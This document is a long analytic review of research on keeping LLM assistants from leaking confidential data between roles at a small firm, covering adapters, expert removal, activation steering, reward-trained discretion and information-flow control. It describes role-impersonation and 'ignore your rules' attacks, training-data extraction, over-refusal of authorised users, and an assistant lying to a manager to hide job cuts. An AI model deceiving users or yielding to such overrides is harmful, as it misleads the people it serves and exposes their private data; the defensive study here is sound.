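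Separation also became harder to demonstrate. On questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, one of the membership tests identified 93% of a single domain's training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. With two domains, it identified 77% for Activate, 53% for Merge and 90% for Union. Merging weakens the model's memory of the permitted texts, which leaves the auditor with less evidence. The lower figures don't mean that forbidden data got in, because a merged adapter contains only the domains merged into it. But the test can't distinguish a leak from a bad adapter, since either could produce a low score.

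Union works best, but the number of training runs can again grow exponentially, up to 1,024 for ten domains. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations, and they concede that none of their methods scales well beyond a handful of domains. That may be enough for the 40-person firm, whose three kinds of user need at most three Union adapters. The firm could retrain them when somebody's role changes.

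### Experts that can be switched off

Another approach divides the model itself. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and a router picks which of them process each piece of text. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes training one expert for each combination of job role and NATO clearance level, using only documents open to that combination. Four roles and five levels, including unclassified, require 20 experts. For each query, the router gives a score of zero to every expert outside the user's access rights and doesn't call it.

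It is a sketch, with no experiment and no measurement of separation. Giving forbidden experts a score of 0 also wouldn't exclude them in most routers. These routers pass scores through a function called softmax, which turns 0 into e⁰ = 1 before scaling, so the forbidden experts would still get a share of the work. The software has to remove them from the list.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built and tested a model with removable experts. They began with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes the public expert and the layers all experts share, and trains one new expert on private data with the public expert running alongside. The owner also trains one router row, a list of numbers that describes which text the expert should handle. Software then assembles the full model by putting the experts side by side and stacking their rows. Owners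 don't have to pool their data, and removing an expert and its row removes the weights trained on that owner's data.

Training each expert alongside the same public one largely avoids the interference that degrades merged adapters. In a trial with three private datasets (maths, code and educational text), the public model averaged 36.9 across a range of benchmarks and the assembled model 46.7. The assembled model averaged only 38.8 when its experts had trained without the public one. A conventional model with access to all the data scored 46.3 when trained with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. In a trial with seven private datasets, assembling the experts raised the average from 42.4 to 52.4.

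Shi and colleagues tested separation by removing the expert trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. They also tried to extract training documents by giving the model the opening of each of 10,000 maths texts and sampling ten continuations. They recovered 1.6% of the texts from the maths expert alone and 0.7% from the assembled model. A public model that had never seen the maths data still produced 0.1% of them, because some openings have only one natural continuation.

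Those rates come from an expert trained on three passes through the data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a model on 100 passes through a small dataset, 60% of the data could be extracted. A personnel archive is small, and a firm that wants the model to retain it will train on it many times, so anyone who can load that expert could probably extract whole letters. For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

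Removal is also slightly less clean if the firm uses the optional last step, which tunes the whole router on public text after the experts are in place. Each router row then adjusts to the presence of all the experts, including any the firm later removes, so a trace of a removed expert's data could survive in the other rows. A firm that wants strict noninterference should skip this step, although skipping it lowered the score in the larger test from 52.4 to 51.3.

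### Steering one shared model by permission

Two teams with several members in common instead leave the model undivided and intervene in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Both found that the same question produces distinguishable activations under different permissions, and they use that difference to steer the model towards an answer the user is allowed to see.

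Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this without any training. They run sample questions for each department and average the activations at a few middle layers, which gives each department an "anchor" *c*. When a user asks something, software measures how far the activations *h* lie from the anchor for that user's permission *p*. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software adds a correction at each chosen layer:

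*v* = α(*c_p* − *h*) − β Σ_*j* (*c_j* − *h*)

The first term pulls the activations towards the permitted anchor, and the second pushes them away from each forbidden anchor *j*. The push is weak, with β = 0.02 against α = 0.6.

The tests used three models and 11,000 synthetic questions covering five departments. With steering, the violation rate, which counts restricted terms in the answers, was between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt only stated the access rules. When users tried to get around the controls, for instance by impersonating another role, they succeeded about 9% of the time against steering, 29% against written rules and 90% against no rules. Answers took 10% to 25% longer with steering. The tests covered only single questions, so they can't show what a patient user would collect over a long conversation.

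Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train the correction instead of computing it from averages. They compared activations with and without a permission statement in the prompt and found that the difference lies mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT projects the activations onto a small set of directions *R*, changes them there according to the user's permission, and puts the change back:

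*z* = *Rh*

*h′* = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*W_p z* + *b_p* − *z*)

Only *R* and the small *W_p* and *b_p* need training, which comes to about 0.002% of the model's size.

The test used medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels each. The model's context included both the record and the question. With no rules, both models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of answers.

| Model | Leaks, rules in the prompt | Leaks, PERMIT | Answer quality (F1), rules in the prompt | Answer quality (F1), PERMIT |
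|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.832 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% | 2.5% | 0.538 | 0.804 |

Prompts that told Llama to ignore its rules or act as an administrator raised the leak rate to 14.0% with written rules and 1.0% with PERMIT. Both models are small, and a stronger one would probably follow written rules better, which would narrow the gap. Raising α above about 0.5 suppressed permitted information as well as restricted information.

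### Whether a steered model knows less

One could argue that steering does make the model effectively ignorant of the diagnosis for that session, if it changes the activations before the model chooses its words and the later layers can no longer recover the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues add that dividing the weights cleanly is impractical anyway, because a model's knowledge is spread across the network and mixed with its general abilities.

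That objection is strong against training a model on everything and then trying to find the part that holds the salaries. It is weaker against adapters and separate experts, because their builders divide the data before training and never have to find the knowledge afterwards. But dividing the data loses the benefit of learning from all of it together, as the poor results of merging show.

The way PERMIT finds its directions also counts against calling the steered model ignorant. PERMIT compares prompts with and without a permission statement, so the directions mainly represent which rule applies, and not necessarily what the salary or the diagnosis is. Moving the activations along them is like giving the model a firmer instruction, one that a user can't easily argue with. The record stays in the context, where the model can read it again at every step. A leak rate measures only what the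 answers reveal. Tests for hidden knowledge, which look for information a model holds but doesn't state, could show how much of the record remains in the steered activations.

Adapters also carry a risk, because the director's adapter sits on the same server and a wrong setting would load it into the manager's session, exposing the whole compartment. But when the setting is right, the manager's session computes its answers without the salary, and nothing the manager types can change that. A steered model includes the salary in every computation, and whether it affects the answer depends on how well a learned correction works for that particular question. Adapters can therefore satisfy noninterference for what they learned, while steering only makes a violation less likely. Sun and colleagues similarly say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls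 without replacing them.

The firm could still use steering where a model has to read a letter containing both the return date and the diagnosis. It needs neither method for the salary, which changes every year and is already stored in a database. The director's session can look it up there, so no model needs to learn it.

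## The case for a model that sees everything and withholds

One sentence in the 40-person firm's letters and emails may contain the return date, the diagnosis and the plan to cut the job. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) starts from documents like these and argues that the model should read everything and decide what to reveal based on who is asking.

Part of their case is that a fact's sensitivity depends on who would learn it. A nurse may need a diagnosis that the front desk should not see, so a hospital can't use document labels to decide who may learn what, unless it creates a new label for every mix of facts and roles. The law also often regulates access by kind of information. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to limit each job role to the categories of health information its duties require, and those categories don't correspond to individual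 files.

Labelling is harder still in a large organisation, which has millions of documents, many of which mix open and restricted facts. Labelling whole documents either blocks facts that people have a right to see or exposes facts that they don't. Srivastav and colleagues consider it infeasible to split so many documents more finely. A language model also draws conclusions that appear in none of its sources, so no source's permissions cover them.

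They also point to answers that are true but deliberately vague. An intern may be entitled to know that the company was profitable, but not that its revenue was $42.5 million. If a filter removes the figures, the model can't work out the vaguer statement.

A filter that makes data less specific, like that of Abdelnabi and colleagues, could presumably also reduce a set of accounts to the word "profitable". But someone would have to foresee that interns will ask about profits and write a rule for it. A model that holds the accounts can produce whatever summary the question requires. It also can't lose the return date to an overcautious filter. So the best argument for discretion is that it is more flexible, but the secret then depends on the model's behaviour.

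### Teaching a model how much each role may hear

To train that behaviour, Srivastav and colleagues generated 100 company records, each with eight layers of information, from public to board-level. One record describes a mobile app called Project Atlas. An intern may see only the first layer, the app's purpose. A business analyst may also learn that it cost $6.7 million to develop, and a department manager that the company expects it to raise market share by 8%. Only an executive may learn of the plan to poach two or three engineers. Another model then rewrote all eight layers as continuous prose, mixing restricted facts with open ones as real documents do. Their second dataset has 2,114 clinical records with six layers and three hospital roles.

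The researchers used reinforcement learning. The model receives the mixed text, the user's role and a question, and writes several answers. A scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends mostly on two rewards.

One reward checks that the level of detail suits the role. A judge, which is a small language model, estimates how much of the answer comes from low, middle and high layers. It also counts the figures and rates the technical and strategic depth. An executive's answer loses points if it contains fewer than 12 figures, and an intern's if it contains more than four. The central term is

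*R* = 2.0 · *M*_auth − 1.2 · *M*_unauth

where *M*_auth is the share of the answer that the role may hear and *M*_unauth is the rest. If the unauthorised share is *u*, this comes to 2 − 3.2*u*, which stays positive until *u* passes 62.5%. On its own, then, this term would reward an answer that was half secrets.

It is also coarse. The judge reports only three bands, and the lowest combines layers 1 and 2, although an intern may see only layer 1. The formula splits that band evenly between the two layers, so an intern's answer gets the same score from this term whether it reveals the app's title (layer 1) or its expected number of users (layer 2).

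The other reward is a penalty for specific leaks. For each fact that the role may not learn, a judge decides whether the answer discloses it, how confident it is (*c*, from 0 to 1), and whether the disclosure is exact, paraphrased or approximate. Leaving aside a small surcharge for personal data, each leak costs

penalty = 3 · (0.85*c* + 0.15*m*)

with *m* = 1 for an exact leak, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. If the judge is certain, these cost 3.00, 2.96 and 2.82 points. Telling the manager that the employee earns "a bit over 80,000" would cost the model nearly as much as giving the figure of 84,000, so the model gains very little by rounding a secret.

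The training needed both the leak penalty and the reward for detail. With both, Qwen2.5-14B leaked at least one forbidden fact in 6.3% of its answers about the company records. The rate was 31.2% without the leak penalty and 29.8% without the reward for detail. Without the reward for detail, the model also stopped distinguishing between roles and gave everyone answers of 50 to 60 words.

This design still needs labels, because the leak penalty requires a list of forbidden facts for every training example. But the firm would have to label only a training sample, since the trained model works on unlabelled text.

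### How much the training gained

Srivastav and colleagues call a disclosure appropriate if the answer is correct and leaks nothing. Across three models and two datasets, 53% to 90% of answers met this standard after their training, compared with 7% to 51% for the other methods they tried on the same models. The table gives results for the best of the three models, with GPT-5.1 for comparison.

| System | Company records: leaks | Company records: appropriate | Clinical records: leaks | Clinical records: appropriate |
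|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, policy in the prompt | 46.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, separate yes-or-no gate | 61.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on sample answers | 55.7% | 42.9% | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.1, policy in the prompt | 17.9% | 79.2% | 27.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the rewards | 6.3% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 85.9% |

The gate failed because it controls only whether the model answers. Once it lets a question through, the model answers in full. Training on sample answers failed for a similar reason, since the samples contained only full answers and refusals.

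Without special training, GPT-5.1 did much better than the smaller models. The range of 7% to 51% therefore overstates what the rewards add for a firm that can buy a strong model, and newer models might narrow the gap further. The benefit also varied a lot, and Llama-3.1-8B still leaked in 38.4% of its answers about clinical records after the same training.

The same small model judged answers in both training and testing, which could make the training look more effective than it was. But a judge model from another developer found a similar gap on the company records, with leaks in 4.5% of answers with training and 51.2% without. Human annotators agreed with the original judge's leak verdicts in 29 of 30 cases.

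The 6.3% leak rate also slightly understates the problem. A quarter of the questions came from executives, who may hear everything, so the rate for the other three roles is about 8%. At that rate, if the leaks are independent, a manager who asks ten such questions has a better than even chance of learning something forbidden. Shorter answers leaked less, and with a 50-word limit the trained model's rate fell to 2.4%.

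All these figures apply only if the software has identified the user correctly and the user can't change the role the model receives. Srivastav and colleagues leave authentication and prompt injection to other defences. They did test some simple pressure, such as an intern claiming to have "just been promoted to Executive". The trained Qwen leaked in at most 8 of 100 such attempts, compared with up to 73 when Qwen had only written instructions.

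Two further assumptions would affect the firm. The first is that each role in the tests may see everything the role below it may see. At the firm, a payroll clerk needs salaries but not shift plans, and the manager needs shift plans but not salaries. The second is that the disclosure policy stays fixed once training ends. If the firm later decided to let managers know the reason for an absence, it would have to retrain the model, whereas with a filter it could edit a rule.

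### Rewards for sending information to the right place

*Contextual Candour* ties each answer to a rank. Other researchers train models on contextual integrity, where the purpose of the message matters as well as the role of the reader. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes one such method, which first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It uses 729 synthetic examples. Each gives an assistant a task and some personal details, and lists which details suit the task and which don't. The model first reasons about whether each detail belongs in the message, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for

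(allowed details included ÷ all allowed details) − (disallowed details included ÷ all disallowed details)

Suppose the shift plan has two allowed details, the employee's name and the return date, and three disallowed ones, the salary, the diagnosis and the note about the job. A perfect plan scores 1. A complete plan that also reveals the salary scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and a refusal scores 0. Training would therefore favour a useful answer with a leak over no answer. Yang and colleagues kept the access rule outside the sum of users' benefits, whereas this score includes it as a penalty that usefulness can outweigh.

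*It Takes Two* (2026) presents a different method, SELFCI, which avoids a single score. The model acts as its own teacher. It first explains why each allowed detail suits the task and why each disallowed detail doesn't. The researchers then run two copies of it on the full record. One copy also reads the reasons for sharing, and the other reads the reasons for withholding. Training moves the model towards the words that both copies favour, with a target proportional to

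*p*_share^½ · *p*_withhold^½

If one copy gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.02, the combined weight is 0.1. A word that both copies rate at 0.2 gets a higher weight, 0.2, because a high probability from one copy can't make up for a very low one from the other.

On new tasks of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B both included what the task needed and left out what it didn't need in 23% of answers before training. Lan's method raised this to 43% and SELFCI to 53%. SELFCI scored highest on all seven models tested, but its scores ranged from 44% to 66%, so even the best model failed to do both in about a third of its answers.

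A model trained with SELFCI did better on a test in which personal details build up over many tasks and a detail that suits one task is wrong for another. After 48 tasks, it had disclosed fewer than 5% of the details it should have withheld, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and about 21% for the model trained with Lan's method. When the teachers received only lists of allowed and disallowed details, without the reasons, one model's success rate fell from 57% to 45%.

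### Is perfect discretion imitated ignorance?

*It Takes Two* defines the ideal that SELFCI aims for. Let *T* be the task, *A* the allowed information and *D* the disallowed information. The ideal is that

P(answer | *A*, *D*, *T*) = P(answer | *A*, *T*)

The model should answer exactly as it would if it had never received the disallowed information *D*. If this holds whatever *D* contains, noninterference follows, since every version of *D* produces the same answers as its absence. Someone reading the answers would be unable to distinguish a model that met this standard from one that had never received the information.

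Why shouldn't the firm simply remove *D*? The usual reply is that nobody has separated *D* from *A* in the firm's letters, and a trained model can separate them for each request. That's fair, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that the extra knowledge is of no use to the manager. The model reads the note about the job only because the note came in the same letter as the return date.

The researchers also tried to train towards the ideal directly, by making the model imitate a copy of itself that lacked the disallowed details. The model got better at withholding, but it increasingly left out information the task required. They explain that removing a secret doesn't teach a model how to use the remaining facts, so the copy wasn't especially good at the task. SELFCI's two teachers, which both see the whole record, gave a better balance between withholding and completing the task.

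*Contextual Candour* also concerns discretion, but its ideal is different. The answer that the company was profitable depends on accounts the intern may not see, since a truthful model would have to answer differently if the company had made a loss. The answer meets SELFCI's condition only if "profitable" counts as part of *A*, and then a filter could in principle supply that one word and remove the accounts. Discretion saves the firm from having to prepare every such summary in advance, but it doesn't let the model do anything for the intern that an ideal filter couldn't.

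### Following a written rule about roles

A firm that can't retrain a model has to write its access rules into the prompt. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested how well models apply such rules when people ask questions of a database. They defined four roles for each of 233 databases, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. The model read the question and the role's permissions, then either wrote a database query or replied "Access Denied".

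The F1 score for refusals combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, and a perfect score is 1. On the easier databases, GPT-4o mini scored 0.80 when it decided whether to refuse and wrote the query in one step, and 0.88 when a second call to the model checked the finished query against the permissions. The check helped the weaker Mistral-7B much more, raising its score from 0.60 to 0.87.

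Training also helped, but mostly on data similar to the training set. After training on the easier set, Mistral-7B scored 0.93 on that set and only 0.66 on the harder one. Every approach did worse with longer policies. On the harder databases, the one-step score fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones, and the two-step score from 0.90 to 0.69. These models are old and small, and current ones probably apply long policies better. But a firm's policy tends to grow as people add exceptions, so the long-policy results are more relevant.

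Klisura and colleagues determined the right answer to each question with ordinary code that compared a known correct query with the role's permissions. This is awkward for defenders of discretion, because such code can also enforce the permissions, as database permission systems already do. The firm needs a model's judgement for its letters and emails, where no such code exists, and that judgement is harder to check.

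In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) simulated organisations with 20 roles and trained models on examples of who may make which ordinary office requests. The best systems made the right decision about 90% of the time. Most recognised a role from outside the organisation almost every time, but they had more trouble with employees who asked for something above their role. The systems turned away between 41% and 82% of these employees on requests adapted from an existing dataset, and between 22% and 75% on requests written for the simulated organisations.

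At the 40-person firm, the manager is therefore a harder case than the recruiter. The manager has a real role, works with the employee and has good reasons to ask about the absence. A request with a small error in its role label could also get past the model. When the researchers corrupted labels, for instance by writing "1..2" for "1.2", no system rejected more than 67% of the requests. Code that checks the label against a list of valid roles would reject all of these requests before the model ran.

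### Several people in one conversation

The tests above involve one user at a time, but Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can keep a secret when people with different access rights share a conversation. In one scenario, the model controls a salary database that an HR director is allowed to use. An engineer without access keeps asking for figures, sometimes falsely claiming authorisation or presenting the request as role-play. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds data from the engineer, and the utility score measures how well it serves the director.

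| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret but often failed to help the director, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually helped the director but often leaked secrets. A firm that looked only at privacy scores might buy an assistant that its own HR department can't use. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so the trade-off is avoidable, but most of the 26 models did clearly worse on one or the other.

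Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A short acceptance test would have missed most of this decline, but the manager will be talking to the assistant for years.

Yang and colleagues then reran some conversations with the other users removed. GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 in the shared conversation to 68.1 when it was alone with the attacker, while its utility score for an authorised user rose from 60.3 in the shared conversation to 99.5 when it was alone with that user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6 when it was alone with the attacker. The presence of other users seems to make some models more cautious and to confuse others. The firm therefore can't assume that a model which keeps secrets in a group chat will also keep them in a private session.

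### What to tell the manager

If the manager asks directly whether the employee's job is safe, a model that never received the note can truthfully answer, "I have no information about that." A model that has read the note and is keeping the secret would be lying if it gave that answer.

SELFCI's ideal requires the discreet model to give the same answers as a model without the note, which would naturally say that it has no information. Taken literally, the ideal would oblige the assistant to lie. The firm can avoid this by having the assistant, with or without the note, say what it will discuss rather than what it knows. If it tells every manager "I don't discuss whether jobs are under review", the sentence is true whether or not a note exists and whether or not the model has read it.

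The sample answers in *Contextual Candour* include both open and silent withholding. In one, a hospital administrator asks about a patient's test results. The model replies that several tests took place, that it can't share the results, and that the administrator should go through the proper channels. The administrator now knows that there are results to ask for and roughly where to ask. In another, an intern asks about the next steps in a hiring plan and hears only that HR will keep everyone updated. Nothing in the reply suggests that the model has just read about 30 planned hires, so the intern could easily believe there was no more to tell.

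The rewards may help to explain the difference. Srivastav and colleagues reward phrases such as "insufficient clearance" and directions to the right office when the model must refuse outright. When it may answer in part, the reward has no term for admitting that it has left something out. They do warn that someone could misuse selective disclosure to withhold information from people with a legitimate right to it, perhaps including an employee who asks about their own file. Unlike an open refusal, a pleasant, empty answer gives that person nothing to challenge.

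But openness can itself reveal the secret. In a third sample, a hospital support worker asks about the same patient. The model says it can't share the test results, then mentions that one test was for a possible brain tumour.

A selective refusal reveals the secret even without a slip like that. Suppose two of the firm's 40 posts are at risk, so that before asking, the manager puts the chance for any one employee at 5%. By Bayes' rule,

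P(at risk | refusal) = P(refusal | at risk) · P(at risk) ÷ P(refusal)

If the assistant reassures the manager about the 38 safe posts and refuses to answer only about the other two, a refusal raises the chance that a post is under review from 5% to 100%. If it also refuses for a tenth of the safe posts, the chance after a refusal is still 2 ÷ (2 + 3.8), or about 34%. The chance stays at 5% only if a refusal is equally likely for every post. The firm could use a fixed reply such as "I can't confirm or deny whether any post is under review", but the assistant has to give it every time. If it told the manager in January that a post was safe, a refusal in February suggests that the post is now under review.

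The assistant could instead deny that the job is at risk. This table compares the possible replies for a model that has read the note.

| Reply to "Is this job safe?" | Is it true? | What a manager who knows the assistant's habits can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this employee's job", only when the post is at risk | Yes, as a description of its instructions | The post is at risk |
| "I can't confirm or deny that for anyone", every time | Yes | Nothing |
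| "I have no information about that", every time | No | Nothing |
| "Yes, the job is safe", every time | Not for the two posts at risk | Nothing |

A well-informed manager learns equally little from the last three replies. A denial therefore protects the secret better than a uniform refusal only by deceiving the manager. A manager who believes the denial may give the employee a project that nobody will be there to finish. Once the cut becomes public, managers will have reason to doubt every reassurance the assistant has given, including the 38 true ones.

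Uniform refusal also prevents the manager of a worried team from getting reassurance that would have been true for nearly all of them. The firm may accept that for job cuts but not for something like holiday dates, so it has to choose carefully which topics the model refuses to discuss.

An AI company's published rules may not prevent a firm from ordering a denial. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec's ranking of instructions also covers its own policies. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. By rank alone, a firm acting as the developer would have overridden that rule with an explicit instruction to deny. A firm that wants its staff to trust the assistant should therefore forbid denials in its own instructions.

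A model that knows less can still mislead with a truthful reply. A manager who hears "I have no information about that" may conclude there is nothing to know. "I don't have access to decisions about posts, so please ask HR" is just as true and doesn't invite that mistake. The firm is still withholding information from the manager, but the assistant has said so openly and doesn't have to keep the secret itself.

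## Letting software outside the model decide what may leave

The 40-person firm can let its assistant read the leave record without trusting it to keep the contents private. Ordinary code can track which data the model has read and block any message to a person who isn't entitled to all of it. The code doesn't judge what the message says or what the model meant.

This technique, called information-flow control, is much older than language models. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything made from that data carries the label too.

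### How labels combine

A confidentiality label can simply be a list of the people who may read something. If a text draws on two sources, only people on both lists may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as an intersection:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose only the director and the manager may read the firm's project file, and only the director and the payroll clerk may read the leave record. A text that draws on both may go only to the director. *SPA* (2026) traces this kind of rule to the Bell–LaPadula model of computer security.

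A separate integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, so a summary that combines the director's notes with a candidate's CV counts as untrusted.

Software can trace which cells a spreadsheet formula used, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's context shaped a particular sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. Once the leave record is in the context, they treat even "Good morning" as derived from it.

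The labels can be as fine-grained as the data allows. In a database, the manager can be on the list for the return date but not on the list for the salary. But if a letter mentions the date and the diagnosis in one sentence, both get the stricter label.

### The leave record and the email to the recruiter

Suppose the director asks the assistant to check the employee's absence and then email the recruiter to arrange a call. At first the context holds only the director's request, which Costa and colleagues treat as public by default. The assistant then fetches the leave record, and the list of people who may read its output shrinks to the director and the payroll clerk. When the assistant tries to send the email, the code blocks it because the recruiter isn't on that list.

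The recruiter cannot change that result with clever wording, but the code also blocks an email that says only "Are you free on Tuesday?"

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, avoids some of these needless blocks. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the next step, sees only the variable's name, such as `#leave_0`. The name works like one of Xia and Park's placeholders, except that the data behind it keeps its label. The planner can send the email about Tuesday because it hasn't read the record. If it puts `#leave_0` in the email, the code finds the label and blocks the email.

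Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents. It can inspect the variable, which copies both the contents and their label into its context, but the code will then block every later email to the recruiter in that session. Alternatively, the planner can have a separate model without tools read the variable and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. FIDES records the type in the answer's label, so a firm can write a policy that releases a yes or no but not free text.

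CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also hides tool results in variables but doesn't give the planner this choice. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. If the director asks the assistant to do whatever the recruiter's latest email requests, CaMeL can't plan the steps, because they depend on the email. FIDES can inspect the email and continue with fewer permissions.

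The firm would have to tighten these designs before using them with several principals. Costa and colleagues assume that replies to the user need no check, but the manager is a user, and a reply is the easiest way for the salary to reach the manager. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats a reply like any other message, with a recipient to check.

The rule for sending data also needs to change. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent may send data if its context is trusted or if the recipients are allowed to read the data. The firm's own personnel records are trusted, so this rule would let an assistant mistakenly email the salary to the recruiter. The firm should only let the assistant send data that the recipients are allowed to read, even when its context is trusted.

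The check also needs to cover data that the call itself will read. Some tools read and send in a single call, and Kravchenko and colleagues tested one that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the code checks only what the model has read so far, it finds nothing confidential and allows the call. Their system adds the label of the data the call will fetch before deciding whether to allow it.

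### Tasks completed and approvals needed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The table shows how many of the tasks GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
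| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut its average task completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points. Some failures were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose less.

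The firm can't use this table to estimate the downsides of using FIDES on its own data, though. In these tests, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Personnel records are mostly trusted but confidential.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison with an unchecked agent is unfair anyway, because companies usually have a person approve each risky step. They therefore counted how often each agent would need a person's approval on the tasks it completed, assuming that the person would always agree. They also designed their own agent, Prudentia, which is FIDES with a planner that knows the labels and policies. These are the results with o3-mini.

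| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, a person approves every risky action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The gap between FIDES and Prudentia was wider with o4-mini. FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7% of the tasks, while Prudentia needed 19.2 and completed 73.2%.

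Prudentia saves approvals partly by asking for them earlier. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users clear confidential data for sending with a single approval, because whether a disclosure is right depends too much on the situation. A person must approve each message instead. The firm can therefore expect to save fewer approvals on the leave record than on the recruiter's emails.

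### Do labels spread until nothing can leave?

The standard objection to information-flow control is label creep. Labels accumulate as an assistant works, and nothing in the basic scheme removes them. By Friday, the firm's assistant may have read something from every compartment, so perhaps only the director would be allowed to read anything it writes.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how far a better layout can prevent this. They simulated teams of agents, without a language model, working through thousands of random tasks of up to 20 steps. Each agent kept the strictest label it had met. The researchers measured the share of steps that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

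Labels spread further when all messages passed through a central agent, because that agent picked up labels from everybody. With four sensitive steps out of 20, this layout added about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Labels stayed more contained in larger teams, but a fully connected team of 20 has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for a team of five. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Labels still spread in every layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system needs some way to remove them.

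Their measure overstates the harm in one respect, because a labelled step fails only if its result has to go to someone who isn't on the list. The director could work with the assistant all week and never notice the labels. The firm can also start each task in a new session and give outside mail to an agent that can't access personnel records. Any notes the assistant keeps between sessions have to retain their labels.

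Like placeholders, variables don't help when the planner needs the contents, as it does with the return date. If the date is in a letter with the diagnosis, a separate model can read the letter and return only a date. The firm then needs a policy that lets a date from a leave letter go to the employee's manager. One date out of a year carries at most log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, too few to hold the text of a medical history.

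Several narrow answers can together reveal an exact figure. If a salary is a whole number below 131,072 (2¹⁷), someone who may ask whether it is above any chosen amount can find it in at most 17 questions. A firm that releases yes-or-no answers therefore has to limit the questions too.

A single answer can also leak through what the assistant does next. Suppose the director tells it to contact the recruiter only if the post is at risk. The planner gets a "yes" and sends "Are you free for a call?" The email contains nothing from the record, but a recruiter who knows about the arrangement learns from its arrival that the post is at risk. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks. Their guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data the agent copies or derives, but not what an observer infers from the agent's choice of steps. They considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially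 forbid outward actions after the agent reads anything confidential.

Kravchenko and colleagues use narrow answers without permanently splitting the system into a planner and a reader. When their agent needs restricted data, software makes a temporary copy of the agent. The copy reads the data, returns one answer from a fixed list, and disappears, and the original agent's label doesn't change. The answer has its own label, so sending it to anyone not entitled to it still needs approval. In tests on simulated business tasks and a public set of attacks, the system kept 64.2% to 91% of its usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

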